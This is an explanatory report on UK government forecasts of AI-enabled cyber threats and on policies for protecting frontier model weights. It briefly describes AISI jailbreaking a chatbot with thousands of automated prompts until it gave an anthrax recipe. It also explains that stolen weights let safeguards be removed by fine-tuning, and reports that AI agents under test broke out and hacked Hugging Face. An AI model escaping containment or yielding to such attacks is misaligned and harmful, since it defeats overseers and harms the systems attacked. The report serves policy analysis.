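# UK government assessments of AI-enabled cyber threats and their consequences for the protection of AI models

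## The institutions, the language of probability and the case for protecting model weights

Since January 2024 the British government has published forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will help people break into computer systems. Two come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that assesses cyber threats and advises on defence. In the same period the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a voluntary code on the security of AI systems, which became the basis for a European standard. The government's institute for testing advanced AI also changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (AISI).

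An attacker can use an AI model as a tool or target the model itself, in the worst case by copying its weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. A government that expects AI to strengthen attackers therefore has a reason to ask how well frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, protect their models. How far the British warnings led to demands for such protection depends partly on who in government had the power to make them, and partly on the exact meaning of the warnings.

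### NCSC, DSIT and AISI

Kyle (2025), then the Secretary of State in charge of DSIT, described the NCSC in a letter to a parliamentary committee as the national technical authority for cyber security, including AI. Its forecasts come from a team called NCSC Assessment, which combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and writes judgements to inform policy. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, describes this method. It also "strongly" encourages organisations to follow NCSC guidance on deploying AI tools securely, but the NCSC is an adviser and cannot require them to do so.

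As a ministry, DSIT could make policy, publish codes and bring bills to Parliament. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in 2023 to drive economic growth and strengthen the UK in science and technology, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. DSIT was responsible for both AI and cyber security when it wrote the code, but it has since lost its functions. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, announced on 22 July 2026, AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. SC Magazine UK reported that cyber security policy went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

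The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside government. Sunak announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of examining and testing new types of AI so that a better understanding of their risks could inform regulation. In June 2026 it reported that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, tested leading models before and after release, and funded outside research. Its testers pass their findings to the developers. Unlike regulators, they do not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* points out.

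AISI has access to unreleased models because developers agree to provide it. In September 2026 it published a letter reporting that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. A month later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* covers both events and describes the access agreements as voluntary.

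None of the three bodies regulates AI developers. In October 2025, a peer asked in the House of Lords whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, made no such commitment and answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, such as when a bank or hospital uses them. Under this approach, data protection, competition and equality legislation still applies to developers, but those laws are not intended to protect models from attackers. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill policy statement*, the only British cyber legislation that spans sectors is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The Regulations cover essential and digital services, not the training of AI models.

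A bill to amend those regulations was before Parliament in late 2026. Ministers tabled an AI amendment to it on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators read the new clause differently. Miller's *Cyber security*, written from a security company, describes a power to gather information after an incident in which someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. Smith's (2026) *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* argues that the clause could cover a developer that is a critical supplier to, say, an energy company, and that ministers could then inspect the developer and require tests. The bill was not yet in force on 1 December 2026, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called it "upcoming". The day before, the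 Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts write "likely" or "unlikely" where a statistician might write a percentage. They seldom have quantitative data to support a judgement, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. But two readers may take "likely" to mean quite different things, so analysts use the probability yardstick, a fixed list of terms, each with an approximate range of probability. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's assessment arm, developed the original in the early 2000s, according to its *communicating probability* (2023). The current version belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office that maintains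 professional standards for analysts across government, who number over 1,700 according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. NCSC Assessment applies the yardstick to every judgement and prediction it makes.

The ranges below come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The last column, calculated from these ranges, shows about how many of every 20 statements using a term should turn out true if analysts use it well.

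| Term | Probability | True out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | up to 1 |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% | 2 to 4 |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% | 5 to 7 |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | 8 to just under 10 |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% | 11 to 15 |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% | 16 to 18 |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | 19 to just under 20 |

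The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. Defence Intelligence explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy.

An analyst may call an outcome likely on the strength of many good sources or of two poor ones. PHIA therefore has a separate rating for analytical confidence (high, moderate or low), which reflects how sound the information and reasoning are and how fast the subject is changing. The published text of the May 2025 assessment uses yardstick terms for probability throughout but gives no confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell how easily new evidence would have changed NCSC's judgements.

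In that assessment, NCSC wrote that if cyber defences lag or stay as they are, there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will have become "more vulnerable" to the most capable attackers by 2027. On the yardstick, a realistic possibility is a chance of between 40% and just under 50%, whereas in ordinary English it may mean anything that one cannot rule out. NCSC therefore judged the outcome slightly less likely than not, but close enough to even that a prudent operator would prepare for it.

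NCSC gave a probability only for the case in which defences fail to keep up, not for the case in which they improve. Quoting the judgement without its opening clause therefore changes the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that defences lag, and that the probability of critical systems becoming more vulnerable is 45% if defences lag and 10% if they do not. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 38%, which is below the band for "realistic possibility".

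A single outcome would be at most weak evidence against the NCSC's judgement, taken here as a 45% chance that critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag. Suppose a rival forecaster had called the same outcome highly likely, at 85%. If defences lag and the systems do become more vulnerable, the result favours the rival by 85 to 45, a little under two to one. If defences lag and the systems do not become more vulnerable, it favours the NCSC by 55 to 15, nearly four to one. Neither ratio is large enough to settle which forecast was better. If defenders keep pace, the condition is not met and the judgement goes untested.

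A long run of forecasts would be a better test. If 20 independent judgements each had a 45% chance of coming true, about nine would do so, and the chance of 15 or more doing so would be less than 1%. A tally that high would show that the assessors had been using too weak a term. The May 2025 assessment contains only one judgement at this level, so it cannot be tested this way.

Evidence that arrives before the deadline can still be used to test the judgement. Under PHIA's common analytical standards, analysts should identify, where appropriate, indicators that would alter their uncertainty. NCSC published none with this judgement, so outsiders have to supply their own. An obvious candidate is a test of whether AI models can find zero-days, flaws that have no security fix yet, in the kind of software that runs power or water systems. If models did this routinely while operators took as long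 as ever to repair their systems, "realistic possibility" would have been too low. Repeated failure by the best models would suggest that it was too high. The wording is also imprecise, since "more vulnerable" has no measure attached and "by 2027" could mean the start or end of that year.

### Model weights and what a thief gains

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. To train the model, the developer runs the program over enormous quantities of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting each number slightly until the output improves. The finished numbers, called the model weights, contain most of what the developer paid for. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without the developer.

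Ordinary users of a closed model have no access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and return its answers. This gives the developer several chances to stop an attacker. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor traffic for signs of misuse, and close the attacker's account.

These safeguards can be bypassed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published by The Indian Express with reporting by The New York Times, describes AISI staff asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first but produced a recipe after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies, which try to fix them. A criminal using the same method through an ordinary account would be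 sending thousands of suspicious requests that the company could read, and any fix would reach every user of the service.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on machines outside the developer's control, where the developer cannot monitor its use or close the thief's account. The stolen copy keeps its refusals, because training builds them into the weights. But the thief can try to get round them, unobserved, for as long as it takes, or remove them by fine-tuning, a short course of further training on chosen examples. The developer cannot repair or recall the stolen copy.

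A thief who wants to run a stolen frontier model still needs a lot of specialised computing hardware, though far less than training one takes, and people who know how to set it up. Using the model against a well-defended target also takes hacking skill. In May 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain necessary. The skill required has been falling as models become able to carry out more of an attack alone. In the summer of 2026, as Miller recounts, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

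The weights of an open-weight model do not need to be stolen, because the developer has published them for anyone to download. For closed models, RAND, an American research organisation, lists controls specific to the weights: encrypting them in storage and in transit, admitting only staff whose role requires access, keeping them on secure servers and not on local devices, separating the networks that handle them, and posting guards at the building. RAND gives a reason for each control. The reasons concern unauthorised access, copying and tampering, which a company would want to prevent for any valuable secret, and do not address what an attacker could do with a copy of the weights.

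### From cyber threat to model protection

The argument for treating weights as more than a trade secret has four steps:

1. AI raises the ability of attackers.
2. Limits on access to capable models limit who gets that benefit.
3. Theft of the weights removes the limit.
4. Weights therefore need protection that matches the capability of the model.

The later sections show which of these steps the UK documents state. Each is open to dispute, and the disputes are largely about quantity.

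The least controversial claim is that AI helps attackers at all. The NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would continue to make parts of a cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, an improvement known as uplift. The size of the uplift matters more than its existence. A model that drafts better fraudulent emails adds little to what criminals could already do, but one that finds zero-days in widely used software might be worth stealing for that ability alone.

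In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, according to the same New York Times reporting in The Indian Express. Open-weight models make such limits on access less effective. NCSC expected most groups to rely on commercial and open-source models, and skilled criminals to focus on getting round the safeguards of the models available to them. If a freely available model is nearly as capable as a closed one, restricting the closed one does little to keep those capabilities from anyone. The case for protecting a model's weights is therefore strongest when the model is far more capable than any available for download, and it weakens as downloadable models catch up.

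Stealing a model loosens the limit on access but does not remove it, because a group still needs the hardware to run the model. The most likely thieves of a well-guarded model are states, and a state able to steal one may already have capable models of its own, so it may gain little from the theft. But the stolen files can be sold or leaked to groups that lack the skill to steal the model themselves.

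The conclusion is that models should be protected in proportion to their capability. A developer that guards its weights as commercial property will spend roughly what they are worth to it. But if a model that is good at hacking were stolen, the damage would fall mainly on others, such as a hospital or water company whose systems the attacker enters. The developer has no commercial reason to spend money on their behalf. The NCSC saw a risk that developers racing to release a market-leading model would put the schedule ahead of security. If developers do behave this way, the four steps imply that advice to them is not enough, and that someone with authority over them has to set the level of protection.

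## October 2023 to May 2024: the first requests to frontier developers

Before the NCSC had published any forecast about AI and cyber attacks, the British government asked frontier developers how they protected model weights. Michelle Donelan, then the Technology Secretary, wrote to the companies in September 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

DSIT took six of the nine topics in its request from voluntary commitments that several leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect their unreleased model weights. They also promised to treat the weights as core intellectual property, which implies that the victim of a theft is the company that owns them. *Voluntary AI Commitments September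 2023* (2023) repeated these promises.

### What DSIT asked about weights

DSIT published its own list of good practice in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023. It called the list a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and left each to judge which practices applied to it. The press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, added that the processes were not mandatory government policy.

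One of the nine chapters has the title "Security controls including securing model weights". It recommends eight practices:

1. Secure the whole AI system, including its infrastructure and suppliers, and test how well the model resists attacks such as attempts to steal it.
2. Identify the assets in the system, including training data and model weights, protect them in proportion to their value, and keep track of versions so that the company can return to a safe one.
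3. Keep developers, system owners and senior leaders up to date on security risks.
4. Prepare a plan for responding to incidents.
5. Monitor the system's behaviour and log what users send to it.
6. Give users secure default settings and tell them which parts of security are their responsibility.
7. Manage physical, personnel and cyber security together.
8. Screen staff and take other measures against insiders.

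Only the second practice mentions weights by name, and the company chooses the measures. The chapter does not include encrypted storage or separate networks, which are both among the controls RAND lists for weights.

DSIT gives general reasons in this chapter. Attackers might steal a model, or the system might leak sensitive data, possibly before the developer had applied important safeguards. A compromised system could cause physical damage, lost business, leaks of confidential information, reputational harm or legal trouble. DSIT does not include offensive cyber capability among these reasons.

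Other chapters do mention AI-enabled cyberattacks. The chapter on testing models lists offensive cyber first among the dangerous capabilities to look for, and gives the example of writing code that exploits software flaws. The chapter on "responsible capability scaling" proposes that companies set risk thresholds in advance, for instance for an increased risk of cyberattacks, and attach extra precautions to each threshold. DSIT wrote that at some thresholds a company might need security controls in place before even its own staff use the model. It also warned that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, because a bad actor could obtain the weights.

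Together, these passages contain nearly the whole argument for protecting weights in proportion to what a model can do, but the chapter on weights does not include it. DSIT's most concrete advice on weights is also in the testing chapter, which says that outside evaluators should use a model through an interface that prevents copying, unless the developer can be sure that a downloaded copy would be safe. DSIT noted that people who obtain a stolen model may remove its safeguards.

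### How the companies answered

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies on the same day as DSIT's paper. Inflection, a smaller American developer, was added late. Scully (2023) named all seven companies to Parliament on 9 November in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*.

Anthropic's answer on weights was a few sentences long and referred readers to its July blog post, *Frontier Model Security* (2023). The post went further than DSIT on both the measures and the reason for them. Anthropic argued that frontier models needed security far above normal commercial practice because of their strategic importance to states. Its main proposal was two-party control, under which nobody has standing access to critical systems and employees must ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a reason. Anthropic said it was still putting this in place, and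 thought governments might eventually use procurement or regulation to make such measures compulsory.

Google DeepMind (2023) expected more attempts to steal frontier models as they became more powerful. The security section of its reply mostly described existing measures, such as round-the-clock monitoring, a team dedicated to insider threats and teams that attack Google's own systems to find weaknesses. Elsewhere, the company said it was strengthening its defences against the theft of weights "that pose significant misuse risks", and was considering risk categories for models, with stricter information security for the more dangerous ones. It also named offensive cyber operations among the things future systems might plausibly do.

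The reply from OpenAI (2023) was mainly about who held copies of its models. OpenAI offered its most powerful models as online services and shared their weights only with its partner, Microsoft. It also paid outside auditors and testers to examine its security. Its tests of GPT-4, then its leading model, help to explain why few people in 2023 worried that models would be stolen for use in hacking. Outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them. Even so, OpenAI asked in a separate post that October how malicious actors might use its weights if they stole them.

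Microsoft (2023) wrote that its layered defences covered model weights. It also supported an internationally coordinated licensing regime for highly capable models. Under such a regime, a regulator could have withdrawn a licence, whereas DSIT's paper gave regulators no equivalent power.

Before the summit opened, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six companies' replies with the 42 practices they counted in DSIT's list. A group of 15 researchers gave each company two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing to meet it. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic received 82% of the available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

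These totals cover all nine chapters, so they are a poor guide to how well each company protects its model weights, but the reviewers also commented on security separately. They praised Microsoft's controls but noted that it could commit more clearly to protecting weights, for example by requiring several people to authorise access. They found OpenAI's controls slightly weaker than those of other companies, and Amazon's physical protection of its data centres particularly strong. Meta lost many of its points on security and preventing misuse, which the reviewers connected with its support for publishing weights.

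The reviewers scored what companies wrote, but a company with a well-written policy can still guard its computers badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI more intelligent than people, made this objection at the time. One of MIRI's two reviewers wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that a company's reply gives an outsider little to judge unless the company openly resists the questions or answers one foolishly. He thought the companies' records would be better evidence. MIRI welcomed DSIT's request on weights but wanted the government to state explicitly that developers could not keep publishing the weights of increasingly capable models.

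### The international guidelines of November 2023

Later in November the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Agencies from 18 countries, including every G7 member, endorsed them. The guidelines are for all providers of AI systems, from start-ups to frontier developers, and cover design, development, deployment and maintenance. In the deployment section, the agencies advised providers to protect the model continuously. They warned that an attacker who acquires the weights, or queries the model through its public interface, may be able to reconstruct how the model works or the data used to train it. They recommended standard cyber security practice, with added controls on the interface to detect and stop attempts to extract confidential information. This advice does not vary with a model's capabilities, such as whether it can write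 attack code.

### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day. The UK government listed them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai is Chinese, whereas the companies that had answered Donelan were American and British. The UK government recorded additional signatories in February 2025.

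In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertook to follow a list of current best practices, one of which was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The wording is the same as the White House's from ten months earlier, except that it leaves out the sentence about intellectual property. OpenAI said on the day of the announcement that the commitments matched steps it had already taken.

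The clause provides little basis for determining whether a company has broken it. A company can keep a promise to invest by spending money, even if the resulting protection is inadequate, and the clause does not specify what kind of attacker the defences should withstand. Because the clause covers "unreleased" weights, a developer of open-weight models has to guard them only until it publishes them.

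The commitments mention weights a second time. Each company agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and to explain how it would keep its models within them, for example through strong security for unreleased weights. A company could therefore promise tighter security for a model that is good at hacking, but it was free to decide whether to do so and at what level of ability.

The companies' commitments were voluntary, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported, though ministers later spoke of putting them into law. No inspector had the right to visit a signatory, and a company that broke its commitments faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

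### Whether the signatories kept their word

The promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, is the easiest to check. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks these frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories by then, and ten of the twelve were from the original group. The six original signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

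DSIT suggested in 2023 that companies prepare to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the agreed precautions were ready. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it reviewed, and for halting deployment in nine.

A published policy may not be in operation. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, examined this at eight companies, including two that were not original signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) relied partly on a survey completed by the companies. The institute rated two of the frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' answers, and another as in progress. It could not tell how far two more had been implemented.

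Both checks concern the frameworks as a whole. The evidence on the weights clause itself comes from the companies. OpenAI (2025) reported "significant investments" in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect its research infrastructure, including its unreleased weights. The wording closely follows that of the commitment, and in this passage OpenAI does not say how much it invested or which attackers the safeguards could stop.

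Anthropic gave more detail in its report on ASL-3, a set of stricter precautions for its more capable models. The measures include requiring two people to approve access, controlling the software on staff computers, and limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because weights are such large files, this limit would make them slow to copy out and give the company more time to notice a theft. An inspector could test these controls, but Anthropic designed them against attackers other than states.

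### Were the early requests more specific?

DSIT's October 2023 paper was more specific than the Seoul commitments about when and why a model needs stronger security, though not about which measures to take. It covered theft during development, the risk of letting outside testers hold copies of a model, and precautions that increase with a model's abilities. The Seoul commitments left out most of this detail, but they were promises by the companies themselves, whereas DSIT had only asked the companies to describe their policies.

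By then DSIT was looking beyond a few frontier developers to everyone who builds or uses AI. The UK government said DSIT's call for views on the planned code of practice covered all AI technologies, including frontier AI. The finished Code has one short provision on weights, which is based on confidentiality and does not mention what a stolen model could be used for.

The government returned to the theft of weights in a later call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*. It put the theft of models, including their weights, first among the possible results of a successful attack, and announced joint research by DSIT, AISI and the NCSC. It also described a technical difficulty, which is that strong protection for weights can make a model slower or less available to users. In 2023 DSIT had treated the protection of weights as good practice that companies could adopt straight away.

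## January 2024: the first NCSC assessment

On 24 January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast of how AI would strengthen cyber attackers over the next two years. The NCSC expected attacks to become more numerous and more damaging, mainly because AI would improve methods that attackers already used. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" in the accompanying press release.

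### The judgements and their probabilities

In the forecast, reconnaissance means researching a target before an attack. Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access, often by phishing, which uses deceptive emails or messages. Malware is malicious software, and ransomware is malware that criminals use to extort money, typically by locking a victim's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

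The main judgements are below, grouped by their place on the probability yardstick.

| Yardstick term | What the NCSC judged |
|---|---|
| Almost certain (about 95% or more) | Cyber attacks will grow in volume and impact over two years. Reconnaissance and social engineering will work better and be harder to detect. Attackers will analyse stolen data faster and train AI on it. Criminal and commercial markets will spread improved tools. |
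| Highly likely (about 80% to 90%) | Only attackers with good training data, expertise and money will make sophisticated use of AI. Defenders will have less time to fix known flaws before someone exploits them. |
| Likely (about 55% to 75%) | Novices' better access to victims' systems will add to the global ransomware threat. AI will make existing ways of developing malware and exploits more efficient. |
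| Realistic possibility (about 40% to just under 50%) | Highly capable states have enough malware to train an AI model to write malware that security filters miss. Over time, data, expertise and money may matter less. |
| Unlikely (about 25% to 35%) | The more advanced uses will arrive before 2025. |

"Unlikely" means a chance of about one in four to one in three, and 2025 was only eleven months away. The NCSC's two-year forecast ran to January 2026, but the NCSC gave no separate probability for advanced uses arriving during 2025.

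The NCSC, unusually, gave no yardstick term for some of the eight key judgements. It stated as fact that AI "lowers the barrier" for novices to gain access to systems and gather information. Critics later disputed this claim more than any other.

The NCSC was less sure about ransomware than its press release suggested. In the assessment, it judged that AI-assisted access would "likely" contribute to the ransomware threat. In the press release, it wrote that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, "including ransomware", which is two steps higher on the probability yardstick. The Record's headline, *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact*, left out the uncertainty.

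### Who gains, and at which stage of an attack

The NCSC divided attackers into three classes and an attack into five stages, and estimated how much AI would help each class at each stage. Two of the stages follow the break-in: lateral movement, in which the attacker spreads from one compromised machine to others on the same network, and exfiltration, in which the attacker copies data out of the network.

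| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised cyber crime groups | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, including phishing and password theft | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Tools, meaning malware and exploits | Uplift is a realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
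| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's scale has four levels, in ascending order: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. The NCSC expected AI to give novices "uplift" in reconnaissance and the most capable states "moderate uplift", which means it expected novices to gain more.

The largest gain in the table is in social engineering by novices. A chatbot can write a message in a language the attacker barely knows, without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing. Skilled groups could already write convincing messages, so they had less to gain.

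A novice can get a large uplift from AI and still be less dangerous than an expert. Suppose AI raises a novice's success from 2 victims per 1,000 phishing emails to 8, and a skilled group's from 40 to 50. The novice's rate has quadrupled, but the skilled group has added more victims and its rate is still much higher. The NCSC did not define how it measured uplift, though the words "from low base" suggest it meant improvement relative to the starting point.

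For malware and exploits, the NCSC put the chance that highly capable states would gain uplift at slightly below even, but did not estimate how large the gain might be. Their entry is therefore only roughly comparable with those for other attackers in that row, which give a size, since a highly capable state might gain nothing or might gain malware that nobody else could make.

The novices' "moderate uplift" in tools is harder to reconcile with the text. In the sixth paragraph, the NCSC judged it highly likely that any limited uplift in malware, exploits and lateral movement would go only to attackers who were already capable. That paragraph may be about developing tools, while the table also counts tools that novices get from others. Elsewhere in the table, the NCSC predicted that organised groups would pass AI-enabled tools on to novices, but it did not offer this as an explanation for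 the difference.

### Data, expertise and the market for tools

The NCSC reasoned that AI would make ordinary attacks succeed more often by improving phishing. A criminal who persuades an employee to open an infected file or give away a password can enter the employer's network and launch ransomware from there. AI can also summarise large amounts of data quickly, which helps an intruder find what is worth stealing.

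When a company releases an update that fixes a flaw, attackers can look for organisations that have not installed it yet. The time between an update's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems was already shrinking, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further by making the search for vulnerable machines faster and more precise.

The NCSC thought that AI could generate malware able to evade current security filters, but only if it was trained on good examples of exploits, and few organisations have large collections of these. More advanced attacks would also require people skilled in both AI and hacking, and the time, equipment and money to support them. The NCSC judged that highly capable states were almost certainly best placed to meet these conditions, and that established criminal groups were likely to have enough data and resources to benefit somewhat.

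The NCSC expected these barriers to weaken partly because attackers could train AI on the data they stole, use the improved AI to steal more, and repeat the process. It did not specify which kinds of stolen data would help with which kinds of attack. In an interview for *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning* (Muncaster, 2024), Pavel Goldman-Kalaydin of the identity-verification company Sumsub mentioned personal information, financial records, intellectual property and system logs. Most of this would help an attacker choose targets and write convincing messages, but it would help less with malware because a company's customer records do not usually contain exploits.

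The NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would also sell their AI tools, just as criminals already rented out ransomware and other services to people who could not make their own. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the fight against organised crime in Britain, reported that some criminals had begun to offer generative AI as a service. Buyers would not need their own training data or expertise, although the quality of what they bought would still depend on the seller's data. In May 2025 the NCSC rated a similar judgement about the spread of AI tools slightly lower, as "highly likely".

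### What the NCSC left out

The forecast assumes that no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" occurs in the two years it covers. The NCSC wanted this assumption kept under review, because a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and the development of zero-day exploits. Its glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. A model that excelled only at finding software flaws would undermine the forecast, but it might not count as transformative AI under this definition.

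AI also helps defenders, for example by detecting malicious emails. The NCSC expected this to offset some of the threat but wrote that more work was needed to find out how much. Its uplift ratings cover only attackers, so they do not show how much more successful attacks would be against defenders who also used AI.

The NCSC also excluded attacks on AI itself, writing that the assessment "does not address the cyber security threat to AI tools" or the security risks of building them into other systems. Stealing a model's weights from a developer's network is a threat to an AI tool, so it was outside the scope. The NCSC did not mention weights in the assessment, but this does not show that it considered their theft unlikely or unimportant. In its international guidelines on secure AI development, published two months earlier, it had warned about attackers acquiring weights, and the assessment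 refers readers to those guidelines.

The exclusion applies more clearly to the theft of a model than to its later use. The assessment was about AI's effect on cyber operations, which includes how much damage a group could do with a stolen model. The NCSC considered publicly available models and tools sold by criminals as sources of capability, but it did not consider stolen models.

In January 2024 this omission probably made little difference to the forecast. Outside specialists had found GPT-4 poor at writing exploits, and a thief who copied such a model would still have lacked the exploit data and expertise that the NCSC considered scarce. The omission would matter more once a developer trained a model that was good at hacking, because its weights would contain much of the scarce ability.

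The House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published nine days after the assessment, covered both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. Peers warned that attackers might poison a model's training data or make it malfunction, and that current security standards were unlikely to withstand sophisticated attackers. In their discussion of terrorism, rather than cyber attacks, they also described the leak of Meta's LLaMA model on the online forum 4chan. Users reportedly took less than two weeks to turn the model into chatbots that produced hate speech, and evaded demands to take it down.

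The NCSC directed its advice at potential victims and asked nothing of the companies that trained AI models. It listed the intended readers as businesses, public bodies, self-employed people and security professionals. In the press release, it urged organisations and individuals to follow its existing guidance, because most ransomware attacks exploited poor basic security and did not need sophisticated techniques.

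### Criticism and later evidence

Most of the early reaction was favourable. The experts Muncaster consulted agreed with the NCSC, and he thought its forecast more useful than warnings from security companies, which have products to sell. The House of Lords committee took its own evidence and reached a similar view, expecting language models to strengthen existing malicious capabilities before they created new kinds of risk. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told the committee that the models made attacks more efficient and lowered barriers to entry, but did not yet offer a large increase in capability.

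Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, disagreed. In TechFinitive's *UK law enforcement agency issues warning about AI-aided ransomware*, he called the effect of generative AI on the growth of cybercrime "overestimated, to put it mildly". He pointed out that most criminal groups had used some form of AI for years, and that ransomware-as-a-service already let newcomers take part. A language model can write a phishing email or simple malware, but it cannot set up servers that stay online despite complaints and takedown attempts, or launder a ransom. He expected beginners who relied on AI to build a ransomware business to fail and be arrested. In the same article, Jake Moore of the security company ESET agreed with the NCSC, arguing that AI lets criminals work faster and on a larger scale.

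The NCSC does not appear to have replied to Kolochenko publicly. It agreed with him that criminals already used AI and that the change would be gradual. Its claim that AI helps novices gain access to systems was also narrower than the one he attacked. A novice who breaks into a company can sell that access to an established group, which already has the servers and the money launderers. Kolochenko's objection is stronger against James Babbage of the NCA, who said in the NCSC press release that AI services were "increasing the number of cyber criminals".

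Two years later, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl raised a more serious problem in *Beyond the Hype*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI. They did not name the NCSC, but questioned whether easier access matters much to ransomware groups, which already have more potential victims than they can handle. When the Cl0p group used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from over a thousand victims, there were signs that it struggled to manage them all. If access is not what holds these groups back, the NCSC's argument that better phishing will lead to more ransomware is weak. Lyne and MacColl thought AI would be more useful for sorting stolen data and finding material for blackmail, which is close to the NCSC's judgement about faster analysis.

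Research on criminal forums also casts doubt on the claim about novices. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the forum Dread, found only partial support for the idea that it had. Neither study tested the NCSC's claims about states.

The NCSC proposed watching for increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks to tell whether attackers were using AI effectively. Volume alone is a poor guide because it does not show how many attackers used AI, and it was already rising before the forecast period began. British organisations suffered 874 ransomware attacks in the first three quarters of 2023, against 739 in the whole of 2022, according to data protection regulator figures cited by The Record. The annual rate had therefore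 risen by about 58%.

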